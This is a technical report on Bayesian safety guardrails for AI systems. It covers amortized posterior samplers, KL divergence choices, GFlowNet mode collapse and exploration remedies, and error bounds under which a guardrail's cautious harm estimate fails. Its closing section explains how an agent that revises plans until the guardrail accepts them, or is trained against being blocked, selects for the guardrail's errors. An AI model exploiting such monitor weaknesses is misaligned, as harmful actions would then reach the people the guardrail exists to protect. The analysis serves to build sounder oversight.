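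Minimizing the forward KL directly requires samples from the true posterior, which the developers lack. *Amortized In-Context Bayesian Posterior Estimation* (Mittal, Bracher et al., 2025) describes the standard workaround. The program draws a theory from the prior, simulates a data set from that theory, and trains the network to assign the theory a high probability given the simulated data. Training minimizes the average of −log q(i | D) over simulated pairs (i, D), which is equivalent to minimizing the forward KL averaged over simulated data sets. The program never has to evaluate or sample the posterior.

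For a guardrail, simulated pairs bring back the problem of rare theories, because the simulator samples theories in proportion to their prior probability. A true theory with a prior of 10⁻⁶ appears on average once in a million simulations. Even then, the data simulated from it may look nothing like the real data, so the network has to generalize from other cases. The simulator must also produce all of the evidence, which is easy for a small regression problem, very hard for a theory of a factory, and even harder for a theory of the world.

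The simulated prior can also be wrong. *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?* (2026) separates the error of networks trained on simulated tasks into parts due to the prior, the amortization and the limited context. Its measure of how well the prior covers the real tasks depends only on the simulated and real tasks, so longer training on the same simulations cannot improve it.

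Reverse KL allows training on real data, which Mittal and colleagues found can substantially reduce prediction error. In one test, they generated data from a Gaussian process, a flexible distribution over curves, while the networks assumed a different nonlinear model. With flexible approximating distributions and training data simulated from the assumed model, the prediction error was 8.6 with forward KL and 0.12 with reverse KL. Training with reverse KL on data from the Gaussian process reduced it to 0.055.

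### Implausible theories as the price of coverage

A network too simple to match the posterior can cover two separate groups of plausible theories only by also covering what lies between them. *Direct Message Approximation (DMA)* (2026) restates a standard theorem that the Gaussian (bell curve) with the lowest forward KL has the same mean and variance as the posterior.

Suppose the theories about the solvent differ only in its reaction rate, measured on a logarithmic scale. The posterior has 90 per cent of its weight in a narrow cluster around 0 and 10 per cent in another around 10, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. The forward-KL Gaussian has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of about 3. It puts 36 per cent of its weight between 2 and 8, where the posterior has almost none. Course notes from the University of Edinburgh show the same failure in a fit centred between two peaks. The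 reverse-KL Gaussian fits the cluster around 0 and puts almost no weight on the fast reactions around 10.

Minka has an even simpler example. Two yes-or-no variables must be equal, and both are 0 with probability 1/4 and both 1 with probability 3/4. The approximation has to treat them as independent. Minimizing reverse KL puts all the weight on both being 1. Minimizing forward KL gets each variable right separately, but then the combinations have these weights:

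| Combination | True weight | Reverse-KL fit (normalized) | Forward-KL fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| both 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/16 |
| both 1 | 3/4 | 1 | 9/16 |
| unequal (two impossible combinations) | 0 | 0 | 3/16 each |

If the guardrail takes its weights directly from the forward-KL fit, it can treat the impossible combinations as plausible. When one of them predicts disaster, the guardrail blocks a harmless action.

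Spreading the weight can also make the guardrail unsafe, because it takes weight away from real possibilities. With a threshold of 0.1, a credible set based on the true weights would include the case where both variables are 0. The forward-KL fit gives that case a weight of only 1/16, so its credible set excludes it but includes both impossible combinations.

The guardrail can avoid both errors by using the network only to propose theories and then computing the prior times the likelihood for each one. *Amortized Factor Inference Networks for Posterior Inference* (2026) takes this approach with a network trained on forward KL. It uses importance sampling, weighting each sample by the prior times the likelihood, divided by the probability that the network gave it. In Minka's example, this weighting removes the impossible combinations and restores the weights of 1/4 and 3/4. Drawing the impossible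 combinations wastes computation but doesn't distort the result.

No such correction can recover a theory that mode-seeking training leaves out, because the network never draws it. But a guardrail that can compute the prior times the likelihood can check for and remove the theories that mass-covering training adds by mistake. For such a guardrail, this difference is the strongest argument for mass-covering training. Minka shows that λ = 2 gives the best proposals for estimating P(D) by importance sampling, because it minimizes the variance of the estimate. This makes the estimated total more accurate, but it does not target harmful theories.

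### Does a more flexible network solve the problem?

Minka advises that the choice of divergence hardly matters if the approximating distributions can fit the posterior well. Every divergence is zero when the approximation q equals the posterior p, so a sufficiently flexible network should be able to reach the same answer with any of them, although training may never get it there.

Soletskyi, Gabrié and Loureiro (2024), in *A theoretical perspective on mode collapse in variational inference*, analysed training on mixtures of Gaussians. They found that the approximation can collapse onto a few modes even when it can represent all of them. They name two mechanisms, mean alignment and vanishing weight. Vanishing weight is consistent with the reverse-KL gradient, in which the update to a hypothesis shrinks as its weight shrinks.

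Simpler approximations can lose modes even at their best fit. In *Mode Collapse of Mean-Field Variational Inference*, Sheng, Wu and González-Sanz (2025) studied approximations that treat all variables as independent and minimize reverse KL. For two well-separated components, they bounded the weight that the best approximation gives to each. Whether it collapses onto one component depends on their relative positions. In Minka's example, no independent approximation can represent the two possibilities because they differ in both variables. An independent approximation could represent both if they differed in only one. Adding a rotation of the coordinates to the approximation improved coverage in Sheng and colleagues' experiments.

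Mittal and colleagues compared the two directions on trained networks. The table gives their results for a transformer with a flexible approximating distribution. The last column is the distance between the network's samples and samples from Markov chain Monte Carlo. The researchers call this distance a crude proxy for the quality of the posterior. Lower is better in both columns.

| Problem | Method | Prediction error | Distance from reference samples |
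|---|---|---|---|
| Centres of two clusters, 5 dimensions | Forward KL | 0.62 | 1.20 |
| | Reverse KL | 0.47 | 3.00 |
| | Draws from the prior | 5.00 | 4.01 |
| Nonlinear regression, 25 dimensions | Forward KL | 539 | 36.32 |
| | Reverse KL | 103 | 36.00 |
| | Draws from the prior | 832 | 36.46 |

In the cluster problem, reverse KL gave better predictions but a worse match to the posterior. The posterior has two modes because swapping the cluster labels doesn't change the data. The forward-KL network found both labellings, while the reverse-KL network found only one. Making the approximating distribution more flexible cut the forward-KL distance from 2.40 to 1.20 but left the reverse-KL distance at about 3.

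Losing a relabelled copy is harmless because both copies make the same predictions. The test therefore shows that reverse KL drops modes, but not what happens when the lost mode makes different predictions. Prediction error would not reveal much about this either, because it is an average, and a theory with weight 0.01 barely affects it.

The regression results are a reason not to rely on forward KL at scale. Its samples were barely closer to the reference than draws from the prior, and Mittal and colleagues suggest that it may have averaged over many modes. Reverse KL predicted much better, but its samples were only slightly closer to the reference. Minka had already advised using a mode-seeking divergence when the approximation fits poorly, because trying to cover everything may then fail altogether. That advice is reasonable for prediction, but a guardrail that follows it gets a usable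 account of only the most likely theories, with no assurance about the rest.

### Why mode-seeking does not find the maximum

A mode-seeking objective finds peaks of posterior weight, which may not be the maximum this search is for. In the extreme case where the network can represent only one theory, its reverse KL is 0.105 nats for Theory 1, 2.4 for Theory 2 and 4.6 for Theory 3. Minimizing the reverse KL therefore selects Theory 1, which predicts a harm of 0.001. Bengio and colleagues likewise note that the best single-theory approximation is at the posterior mode.

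The term "mode-seeking" is also slightly misleading. Minka found that when λ is a large negative number, the best single-peaked fit covers the mode with the most total weight, which need not contain the highest point. The approximation can therefore cover a broad group of similar harmless hypotheses and miss a narrow group of harmful ones, even if the narrow group contains the most probable individual hypothesis.

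Sharpening the posterior makes Theory 3 even harder to find. Halving the sampling temperature squares the weights and rescales them, which reduces Theory 3's share from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 8,000. The low-temperature search that Bengio and colleagues propose can therefore help only if the distribution it sharpens also accounts for predicted harm.

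## Why do trained samplers miss hypotheses, and what improves their coverage?

A GFlowNet (generative flow network) trained in the simplest way learns only from its own draws, so, like other samplers trained this way, it can permanently stop drawing a theory. But developers can also train it on theories from any other source, and most attempts to improve its coverage rely on this.

*Flow Network based Generative Models for Non-Iterative Diverse Candidate Generation* (Bengio, Jain et al., 2021) introduced GFlowNets with drug design in mind. Laboratories test molecules in large batches, so they want many different promising candidates, but ordinary reinforcement learning tends to converge on a single one. A GFlowNet learns to produce each molecule with probability proportional to a score called the reward. In a guardrail, the GFlowNet produces theories instead of molecules, and the reward is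 the prior times the likelihood.

### Building a theory one choice at a time

A GFlowNet starts with an empty object and adds one piece at a time until the object is complete. In the solvent example, the first choice could be whether the solvent reacts with the residue. Choosing "no" completes Theory 1. After "yes", the network chooses between "sometimes", which gives Theory 2, and "nearly always", which gives Theory 3. Only the ratios between rewards matter, so let the three theories have rewards of 90, 9 and 1.

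We can find the right probability for each choice by treating each finished theory's reward as the amount of water that must reach it. Of the 100 units that leave the start, 90 flow to "no" and 10 to "yes", and the 10 then divide into 9 and 1. A network that picks each branch in proportion to its flow chooses "yes" with probability 0.1 and then "nearly always" with probability 0.1, so it builds Theory 3 with probability 0.01, which is the theory's posterior weight. Bengio, Jain and colleagues proved that this works for any such network of choices, as long as the flow into every partly built object equals the flow out of it.

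The network can often build the same theory in several ways. For example, it can build a theory with three separate mechanisms by adding them in any of six orders. A program that treated each order as a different object would draw this theory six times too often. GFlowNets avoid this error by letting the flows from different routes merge.

Most of the experiments described here use a training rule called trajectory balance. A trajectory τ is the sequence of choices that leads to a finished theory x, and P_F(τ) is the probability that the network makes those choices. A second, backward policy takes the finished theory apart one piece at a time, and P_B(τ | x) is the probability that it retraces the same route. R(x) is the reward, and Z is the network's estimate of the sum of all rewards. The balance condition is

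Z × P_F(τ) = R(x) × P_B(τ | x),

and the loss for one trajectory is the squared logarithm of the ratio of the two sides:

L(τ) = [ log( Z × P_F(τ) / (R(x) × P_B(τ | x)) ) ]².

In the solvent example, only one route leads to each theory, so P_B is 1. For Theory 3, the left side is 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1, which equals the theory's reward. If the loss is zero for every trajectory, the network samples each theory in proportion to its reward, and Z is the true total reward.

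### Why the omission hides itself

The guarantee requires balance on every trajectory, but training only checks the trajectories that the network draws. Suppose the network's probability of building Theory 3 has fallen to one in a million, it divides the remaining probability between Theories 1 and 2 in the correct ratio, and its estimate of Z has settled at 99. The loss is then practically zero for Theories 1 and 2, but 85 for Theory 3. Because the network almost never draws Theory 3, the average loss over its own draws is only 0.000085. A developer watching this average would conclude that training had finished.

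The network will draw Theory 3 about once in a million attempts, and until then nothing pushes its probability back up. Longer theories make the wait much longer because the probabilities of the choices multiply. If a theory needs five choices that the network makes only one per cent of the time each, the network builds it about once in ten billion draws. *Mixture of GFlowNets* (Younis, Viviano and colleagues, 2026) uses this to explain why larger batches help so little. Every draw in the batch comes from the same network, so most of the extra draws land on modes it already finds.

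Training a sampler on its own draws is called on-policy training. *Reinforced Sequential Monte Carlo for Amortised Sampling* (Choi, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) notes that the average gradient of trajectory balance in on-policy training equals that of the reverse KL divergence, up to a constant factor. On-policy GFlowNets are therefore mode-seeking, and the paper reports that they collapsed severely on targets with many peaks.

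The loss can be evaluated on any trajectory, without correcting for how often the process that produced it does so. This allows off-policy training, in which the trajectories come from a source other than the sampler being trained. Bengio, Jain and colleagues showed that the correct solution stays the same under off-policy training, provided that the source can produce everything the correct sampler would and the network is flexible enough.

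### Would a different loss be enough?

The squared loss leads to reverse KL, so one remedy is to choose a loss that gives a mass-covering divergence instead. Let t be the logarithm of a theory's true weight divided by the weight the network gives it. The average on-policy gradient is that of reverse KL for the squared loss, t²/2, and that of forward KL for the loss eᵗ − t − 1. When the network draws Theory 3 with probability one in a million, the squared loss for that theory is 42, while the other loss is nearly 10,000.

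This corrects the average gradient but does not help the program find Theory 3. A batch of 1,024 draws has about a 0.1 per cent chance of including that theory. The other 99.9 per cent of batches contain no information about it under either loss, and the rare batch that includes it produces an enormous correction, which can destabilize training. Using a different divergence changes how strongly the network reacts to a neglected theory, but something still has to propose that theory.

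Changing how the network updates its parameters has the same limit. *Information-Geometric Forward Policy Training in GFlowNets* (Raykov and Veiga, 2026) uses the natural gradient, which measures each step by how much it changes the sampler's distribution. In a sampler that stores separate probabilities for every partly built object, the ordinary gradient for an object shrinks as visits to it become rarer. The natural gradient divides by the frequency of visits, which in principle cancels the shrinkage. But when the program estimates the gradient from draws, an object it has not visited contributes no gradient to rescale. Raykov and Veiga report better convergence and a closer match to the target in some tests, and they present their method as a complement to better exploration.

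### Random exploration and replay

The simplest way to explore is to make some choices at random. In ε-exploration, the program picks uniformly among the available choices with a small probability ε at each step and otherwise follows the network. This gives every theory some chance of appearing, but Dall'Antonia, da Silva and colleagues (2026) point out in *Avoid What You Know* that a theory can be extremely unlikely under both the collapsed network and the uniform choices. Suppose a theory requires five two-way choices that the network practically never makes. At ε = 0.01, the program makes each one with probability 0.005, and makes all five about three times in a trillion draws.

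Replay stores objects from earlier in training and trains on them again, usually favouring those with a high reward or a high loss. It can stop the network from forgetting a rare theory, but only if the program has already drawn that theory.

*Adaptive Teachers for Amortized Samplers* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2024) compared these methods on grids designed to mislead the sampler. The sampler starts in one corner and at each step either increases one coordinate or stops and collects the reward for that point. The best points have a reward of about 2. The reward around them is only 0.00001, and a region in the middle has a reward of 0.1, which can trap a sampler that has not found anything better. The researchers designed the grids, so they knew every mode in advance. The table gives the average number of modes each method found over five runs.

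| Method | 2-dimensional grid: 65,535 points, 2,601 modes | 4-dimensional grid: 1,042,685 points, 1,296 modes |
|---|---|---|
| On-policy training | 734 | 17 |
| ε-exploration | 673 | 24 |
| Extra reward for novelty | 1,045 | 25 |
| Replay favouring high reward | 2,165 | 120 |
| Replay favouring high error | 2,055 | 47 |
| Adaptive Teacher | 2,453 | 247 |

Random exploration made almost no difference, and on the smaller grid it found fewer modes than on-policy training. Replay helped far more, but on the larger grid even the best replay method found only 9 per cent of the modes.

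The researchers also measured the average difference, over all points, between each sampler's probabilities and the target's. On the larger grid, this error was 1.635 millionths for on-policy training and 1.634 millionths for the Adaptive Teacher, although the Adaptive Teacher had found 15 times as many modes. A developer who looked only at the average error would have missed this difference in coverage.

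### Training a second network to find the errors

Kim and colleagues train a second GFlowNet, the Adaptive Teacher, to find objects on which the main GFlowNet, the Student, has a large error. In the basic version, the Teacher's reward for an object is the Student's squared log error on it. They multiply this reward by 20 if the Student draws the object too rarely, so that the Teacher concentrates on modes the Student misses. The Student trains on both its own draws and the Teacher's, mixed equally in the grid tests.

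In the solvent example, Theory 3 would give the Teacher a reward of about 1,700, and the other two almost nothing. A perfect Teacher would therefore propose Theory 3 nearly every time until the Student learned it, then move on. Unlike replay, the Teacher can propose objects that neither network has drawn before, if they resemble objects on which the Student's error was high.

But the Teacher can learn where the errors are only from objects that one of the networks has drawn. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that in much larger spaces the Teacher may itself collapse onto some of the modes the Student misses, and they suggest using several Teachers. In their experiments, the share of modes found fell in larger spaces, from 94 per cent on the grid with 65,535 points to 19 per cent on the grid with about a million.

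The method suits a guardrail partly because the log error depends on the ratio between two probabilities rather than on their size. A theory with a true weight of 10⁻⁸ that the Student draws with probability 10⁻¹² has the same error as Theory 3 in the example, though it would barely affect either KL divergence. But an implausible theory with a weight of 10⁻³⁰ can also have the same error, and there are vastly more implausible theories than plausible ones. To reduce this problem, the researchers multiplied the Teacher's reward by the square root of the object's own reward in all but the grid tests. Among theories with equal errors, the Teacher's reward for one with a weight of 10⁻⁸ is then about a ten-thousandth of the reward for one with a weight near 1.

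Kim and colleagues also tested the method on a mixture of 25 Gaussian peaks in two dimensions, using two measures of fit. The evidence lower bound uses the sampler's own draws and equals log Z minus a reverse KL divergence. The evidence upper bound uses draws from the true target and equals log Z plus a forward KL divergence. Both divergences compare whole trajectories. Since log Z was zero here, a perfect sampler would score zero on both bounds.

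On-policy training gave a lower bound of −1.1 and an upper bound of 18.3, while the Adaptive Teacher gave −0.14 and 0.12. A sampler that reproduced one third of the distribution perfectly and missed the rest would have a reverse KL of 1.1, so the lower bound can look only slightly off even when the sampler misses most of the distribution. The upper bound reveals the omission, but computing it requires samples from the true distribution, which a guardrail's developers do not have.

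### Pushing a second sampler away from known regions

Dall'Antonia and colleagues argue that a Teacher whose reward mixes error with the original reward may keep returning to regions that the main sampler already represents well. Their alternative, Divergent Trajectory Balance, trains the second sampler, called the explorer, to avoid those regions. The method divides how often the main sampler draws each object by how often it should. If this ratio is above a threshold, the explorer's target probability for that object is zero. Otherwise, the explorer should draw the object in proportion to its reward, or to a power of the reward. The threshold was one fifth in several of the tests.

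In the solvent example, the main sampler draws Theories 1 and 2 about as often as it should but draws Theory 3 ten thousand times too rarely, so the explorer's target is Theory 3 alone. If both samplers have collapsed onto the same region, the explorer's gradient provably pushes the explorer out of that region on average.

The main sampler trains on batches from both samplers. The explorer's batch is weighted by the share of total reward it is estimated to cover, here 1/(99 + 1), or 1 per cent. Theory 3 then contributes 0.85 to the average loss, compared with 0.000085 under on-policy training.

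This weighting causes a problem for a guardrail. If the only missing theory had a posterior weight of 10⁻⁸, the explorer's batch would count for about a hundred-millionth of the training loss, unless the developers raised the explorer's reward to a power below 1. The explorer might find the theory, but the main sampler would hardly learn from it. The guardrail could avoid this problem by directly checking the theories the explorer finds.

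Dall'Antonia and colleagues report that their method converged faster than Adaptive Teachers and ε-exploration on a 16-by-16 grid. In a search for antimicrobial peptides of up to ten amino acids, a space of about 10¹³ candidates, it found roughly ten times as many distinct peptides that a classifier rated at least 95 per cent likely to work. Without the total number of such peptides, we cannot tell what fraction the sampler missed.

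Some of their other tests measure coverage even less well. For strings of 32 or 64 bits, the researchers chose a set of modes and set each string's reward by its distance from the nearest one. They then reported the average reward of the 200 best distinct strings each method found. With 64 bits, changing one bit of a mode lowers the reward by only 27 per cent, so a sampler that found only one mode and its closest neighbours would still average about 60 per cent of the mode's reward.

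### Combining the sampler with sequential Monte Carlo

Sequential Monte Carlo is an older method that moves a population of samples, called particles, toward the target in stages. At each stage, it weights the particles by how well they fit an intermediate target, and it can then copy those with large weights and discard those with small ones. Choi and colleagues used the trained network to propose the moves and the weighted particles to train the network. If a particle reaches a region that the network undersamples, it gets a large weight, so the network trains on it often.

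The weights can become so uneven that a few particles dominate training and make it unstable. To prevent this, the researchers flatten the weights just enough to keep a minimum effective number of particles. They also store past particles and select which to replay by importance weight, which reflects how underrepresented each particle was when the program drew it.

The clearest test used a mixture of 40 Gaussian peaks in five dimensions. The researchers constructed this target, so they could draw true samples from it. The last column gives the distance between those samples and the network's.

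| Training data | Evidence lower bound (higher is better) | Evidence upper bound (lower is better) | Distance from true samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own draws | −5.19 | 3,157 | 3,110 |
| With importance-weighted replay | −4.48 | 1,183 | 2,814 |
| With sequential Monte Carlo | −10.56 | 30 | 331 |
| With both | −11.46 | 2.3 | 83 |

Combining the two methods reduced the upper bound from 3,157 to 2.3, so the combined sampler covered the target far better. Yet its lower bound was the worst of the four. Like the reverse KL divergence, the lower bound favours a close match to a few peaks over full coverage. It is also the only measure in the table that developers could compute without samples from the true distribution. Developers who chose a sampler by its lower bound would have rejected both samplers that found most of the target.

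The results also depended heavily on details. In two dimensions, importance-weighted replay alone was enough to cut the upper bound from 273 to 0.88. In five dimensions, adding ordinary replay to sequential Monte Carlo raised the average upper bound from 30 to about 5,000, with large differences between runs. Choi and colleagues show that their combination can recover a collapsed sampler, but a developer who made a slightly different choice could lose the benefit and be unable to tell from the lower bound.

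### Training several samplers to miss different modes

Training several samplers can improve coverage if they miss different modes. Samplers trained separately on the same reward can still settle on the same modes, so Younis and colleagues divide the space between them. A classifier gives each sampler a share of every object, and the shares of an object add up to 1. Each sampler trains on the original reward multiplied by its share. The classifier learns from the objects each sampler draws, so an early difference between samplers grows into a division of the space.

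To draw from the whole population, the program picks a sampler with probability proportional to its estimated total reward, then draws an object from it. If every sampler matches its own target, the combined draws match the original target, because the shares add up to 1. In a second version of the method, each sampler can also send up to 128 of every 1,024 draws to the samplers the classifier assigns them to.

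The researchers gave each method the same total budget of 262 million draws, divided among 2 to 64 samplers. One test, based on a genetic map of wheat, asked for combinations of genes that meet a breeding target. An exact count showed 1,024 optimal combinations. With 64 samplers, the version with exchange found 39 per cent of them, independent samplers found 31 per cent, and 64 copies of one network that pooled their gradients found 20 per cent. Dividing the space without exchanging objects did no better than independent training.

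The space in this test was small, with 20 gene positions and two settings for each, or about a million combinations. Listing every combination would have found all the optima using 0.4 per cent of the budget. Listing is impossible for realistic theories, but the comparison shows how strongly trained samplers can concentrate on solutions they have already found.

The optima differed in reward, however, because the reward penalized combinations that rarely arise in breeding. Even a perfect sampler would draw some of them very rarely. The missing 61 per cent may therefore include many low-weight optima, whose omission matters most to a guardrail. The reported figure counts all optima alike, so it does not show whether this is the case.

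The benefit of dividing the space also depends on the problem and the loss. On a grid with 1,023 isolated spikes and almost no reward elsewhere, no method gained from having more samplers, because the difficulty was reaching any spike at all. Subtrajectory balance applies the balance condition to parts of a trajectory as well as to the whole. With this loss, independent samplers on one grid found 91 million modes with two samplers and 82 million with 64, and all the methods tested finished within 7 per cent of each other. With a third loss, detailed balance, the version with exchange often did worse than the alternatives. Younis and colleagues conclude that the gains under trajectory balance depend on how much the other methods worsen as the number of samplers grows.

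Their figures count every mode that any sampler drew at any point in training. A trained population may rarely draw a mode it found earlier, so the counts measure discovery during training rather than the coverage of the finished samplers. A guardrail could still use those modes if it stored them.

### Starting from theories that people have written

Bengio also proposes addressing missing modes by training the sampler on theories that people have already written down. If the sampler still missed a theory, it would at least be one that people had missed too.

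Off-policy training makes it easy to learn from theories that people have written down. The program takes a written theory, uses the backward policy to find a sequence of choices that builds it, computes its reward and trains on the result. If a chemist had written down Theory 3, its error of 85 would show up the first time the program trained on it. The network might also learn to propose similar theories that nobody had written down.

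A guardrail does not need the sampler to find theories that people have already written. It can store these theories and check every proposed action against each one, so a training failure cannot cause it to miss them. This seems the most dependable part of the proposal, but it requires complete theories, and people mostly write partial ones. If someone completes a partial theory badly, it will fit the data poorly and look less plausible than it should.

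The claim about the remaining gaps is weaker, because people also think of new theories when they see a new proposal. A chemist who hears about the solvent for the first time may suspect a dangerous reaction that appears in no document. The written record only contains what people thought of before the question came up, so a sampler seeded with it could miss dangers that a human reviewer would notice. Asking reviewers to add theories for each important action would narrow this difference, but it would be slow.

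Even if the sampler and people had exactly the same gaps, the result would be a comparison with human judgement and not a sound bound, because a theory that no person has thought of can still be true. Matching what people know may be good enough for familiar actions. It is less reassuring when an AI system proposes an action that works through a mechanism nobody understands, because the guardrail and its human reviewers would then miss the same danger.

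### Much smaller weights

The modes in most of these benchmarks are the most probable objects in the space. On Kim and colleagues' four-dimensional grid, every mode has the same reward and a weight of about 0.0007. The cautious bound may require finding theories with weights near 10⁻⁸, about 70,000 times smaller.

One test by Younis and colleagues did involve small weights. They trained four samplers on a grid with 1,024 modes, each with a weight of about 7 × 10⁻⁶. The combined samplers drew all the modes almost equally often, and the KL divergence from the correct distribution was only 0.00015. A small weight therefore does not by itself prevent good coverage. But each mode was still more probable than any other single point, because the other 99 per cent of the weight was spread over far more points. A guardrail has to find theories that are much less probable than their rivals, while its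 sampler tends to draw those rivals instead. A more relevant benchmark would include modes with a millionth of the reward of the largest ones and count the small modes separately.

A sampler can also miss theories because there are too many to draw them all. With a threshold of 10⁻⁸, a credible set can contain up to 100 million theories. If each had a weight of 10⁻⁸, 262 million exact draws from the posterior, the budget Younis and colleagues used, would still miss about 7 per cent of them. To cover the rest, the network would have to generalize, giving the right weight to theories it has never drawn.

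Younis and colleagues designed one of their grids so that generalization should help. A parity rule determines where the modes are, so a sampler that has learned the rule from some modes can predict the others. Such a grid can have 69 billion modes, but the researchers counted only those that the samplers visited, so we can't tell from the count how well the samplers would have predicted the rest. A dangerous theory also may not follow the same pattern as similar theories. If one rare impurity makes an otherwise harmless solvent toxic, a network trained on thousands of harmless variants is unlikely to propose that this one is toxic.

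## When does approximation error make the bound false?

No trained sampler reproduces the posterior exactly, so a guardrail that relies on one can be safe only if the cautious bound still holds despite some error. Some errors only make the guardrail block too many actions. Others exclude the true theory from the credible set, and the reported bound can then be lower than the true probability of harm.

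### Missing modes, spurious modes and inaccurate weights

Bengio distinguishes three kinds of error and worries most about missing modes. The other two are spurious modes, which are wrong hypotheses that the network treats as plausible, and slightly inaccurate weights.

The table applies these errors to the three-theory example at α = 0.005, where the exact posterior gives a bound of 0.9.

| Error | Reported bound |
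|---|---|
| Missing mode: the network drops Theory 3 | 0.2 |
| Spurious mode: a false theory with weight 0.05 predicts a harm of 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Spurious mode: a false theory with weight 0.6 predicts no harm | 0.2 |
| Inaccurate weight: Theory 3 gets 0.006 instead of 0.01 | 0.9 |
| Inaccurate weight: Theory 3 gets 0.004 instead of 0.01 | 0.2 |

Spurious modes usually only make the guardrail too cautious, and developers can find them by sampling hypotheses from the network and checking them against the data. Bengio suggests handling inaccurate weights with confidence intervals based on the measured training error. He adds that even a system that misses some modes would be confidently wrong about harm less often than one that commits to a single hypothesis.

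The table's third row shows that a spurious mode can also make the guardrail unsafe. The false theory takes 60 per cent of the weight from the others, which reduces Theory 3's weight from 0.01 to 0.004, below α. With Theory 3 excluded and the false theory predicting no harm, the bound falls to 0.2. Computing the prior times the likelihood for each theory would prevent this.

The last two rows show that a missing mode and an inaccurate weight differ only in degree. Bengio defines missing modes as hypotheses with high posterior probability, but the cautious bound may depend on theories with weights near 10⁻⁸. Small errors can also change the bound sharply. Reducing Theory 3's weight from 0.006 to 0.004 changes the posterior average by about 0.002 but lowers the cautious bound from 0.9 to 0.2. The bound's safety therefore depends on how far the network can underestimate a theory's weight before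 the theory falls below α.

### How far off can the weights be?

Bengio and colleagues list the effect of approximation error as an open problem and ask how to correct for it conservatively. Some simple conditions follow from their proof of Proposition 4.5, which combines two facts. The credible set contains every theory whose weight is at least α, and with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's weight never drops below δP(i*).

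If the guardrail uses approximate weights q that add up to 1, it still admits every theory whose weight under q is at least α. The bound therefore holds as long as the true theory's weight under q is at least α whenever its exact weight is at least δP(i*).

Suppose q gives every theory at least 1/c of its exact weight. The true theory then has an approximate weight of at least δP(i*)/c, so it stays in the credible set with probability at least 1 − δ if

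α ≤ δP(i*) / c.

With α fixed, the guaranteed confidence falls to 1 − cα/P(i*). In the three-theory example with equal priors and α = 0.005, exact weights guarantee 98.5 per cent confidence. If the network can underestimate weights tenfold (c = 10), this falls to 85 per cent, and at c = 67 there is no guarantee. The condition must hold at every step the guardrail runs and for every theory that could be true, although the network may ignore theories whose exact weight is below δP(i*).

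Developers may know only the total variation distance between q and the posterior. This distance, ε, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any set of theories. A single theory can lose at most ε of its weight, so the bound holds if

ε < δP(i*) and α ≤ δP(i*) − ε.

If ε is as large as δP(i*), the network may give the true theory no weight, and no choice of α guarantees that the credible set contains it.

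A limit on the forward KL divergence gives a weaker guarantee. Let κ be that limit, let p be a theory's exact weight and q its approximate weight, and group all the other theories together. Grouping cannot increase the divergence, so

κ ≥ p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)) ≥ p log(p/q) − p.

The last step uses the fact that (1 − p) log(1 − p) is never less than −p. Rearranging gives

q ≥ p × exp(−1 − κ/p).

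When p = 0.01 and κ = 0.05, the network must give the theory a weight of at least 2.5 × 10⁻⁵. When p = 10⁻⁸ and κ is the same, the exponent in this lower limit is about −5 million, so the guarantee is useless. To keep the true theory in the set, α can be no larger than the lower limit at p = δP(i*).

The next table compares the conditions in two cases. In the three-theory case, the priors are equal and δ is 0.05. In the second case, the true theory takes 20 bits to write down and δ is 0.01, so δP(i*) is about 10⁻⁸.

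| What the developers know about q | Largest safe α, three theories | Largest safe α, 20-bit theory |
|---|---|---|
| It is exact | just under 0.017 | about 10⁻⁸ |
| It gives every theory at least a tenth of its weight | 0.0017 | about 10⁻⁹ |
| Its total variation distance is at most 0.01 | 0.0067 | none |
| Its forward KL divergence is at most 0.05 nats | 0.0003 | practically zero |

Only the condition on c works for small weights, because it limits the relative error in each theory's weight rather than the error across the whole distribution. To keep a theory of weight p within a factor of ten of its correct weight, the forward KL must be at most about 1.3p.

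The trajectory balance loss used to train GFlowNets also measures relative error. But to establish c, developers would need a limit on the loss for every theory that might be true, not just on its average over the network's own samples.

### Wrong harm predictions and failed searches

Even when a program has the right theories, it can miscalculate the probability of harm they predict. If it underestimates this probability by at most η for every theory in the credible set, adding η to the reported maximum makes the bound sound again. With a limit of 0.1 and η = 0.02, the guardrail would block any action whose reported maximum is above 0.08.

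This correction requires a very accurate approximation when the acceptable probability of harm is very low. If the limit for a catastrophe is one in a million, η must also be below one in a million, or the guardrail blocks everything. Keeping the average error below η is not enough, because the maximum often comes from one theory, and the program's error on that theory may be much larger than average.

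The search can also fail to find the worst member of the credible set. Let β be the largest probability of such a failure on a single query. This risk accumulates with the number of queries, but δ does not, because Proposition 4.5 holds for all times and all contexts at once. If the true theory stays in the credible set throughout a history of observations, it is there for every query.

Combining the errors gives a guarantee for T queries. If α is at most δP(i*)/c, then with probability at least 1 − δ − Tβ, the true probability of harm at every query is at most the reported bound plus η. The failure probability of δ + Tβ may overstate the risk, because many failed searches make no difference, as when the program misses the worst theory but finds another that is bad enough to block the action.

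Keeping Tβ at 0.01 over a million queries requires β = 10⁻⁸. This is feasible if each search makes fresh, independent draws. If the sampler has a 1 per cent chance of drawing a theory on each attempt, finding it with that reliability takes about 1,830 draws, compared with about 300 for 95 per cent reliability. But if the sampler never draws the theory, β is 1 for every action on which that theory determines the maximum.

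### When an agent selects actions that pass

With an exact guardrail, the bound in Proposition 4.5 also holds against an agent that looks for weaknesses. As long as the true theory is in the credible set, the bound holds for every action, including those the agent chose because they looked safe. An approximate guardrail keeps this protection only if η and β hold for every action the agent can propose. If developers measured η and β as averages over a set of test actions, the agent may propose actions on which the errors are much larger.

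Suppose a guardrail estimates the log-odds of harm, log(p/(1 − p)) for a harm probability p, with random errors that follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Suppose also that the agent considers 1,000 actions, each with a true harm probability of 0.2. The lowest of the 1,000 estimated probabilities would typically be about 0.01. If the guardrail blocks every action with an estimated probability above 0.02, about six actions would pass, and an agent that kept trying would probably find one. Each action that passes is at least ten times as likely to cause harm as the guardrail estimates, even though its log-odds estimates are unbiased across all 1,000 actions.

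A program that revises a rejected plan until the guardrail accepts it selects for the guardrail's errors, even without any intent to cause harm. Training that penalizes an agent each time the guardrail blocks it does the same. Some of the actions the agent learns to propose will be harmless, but others will pass because the guardrail misjudges them. Bengio and colleagues point out that neural networks are also vulnerable to adversarial attacks, in which someone alters an input to cause a wrong output.

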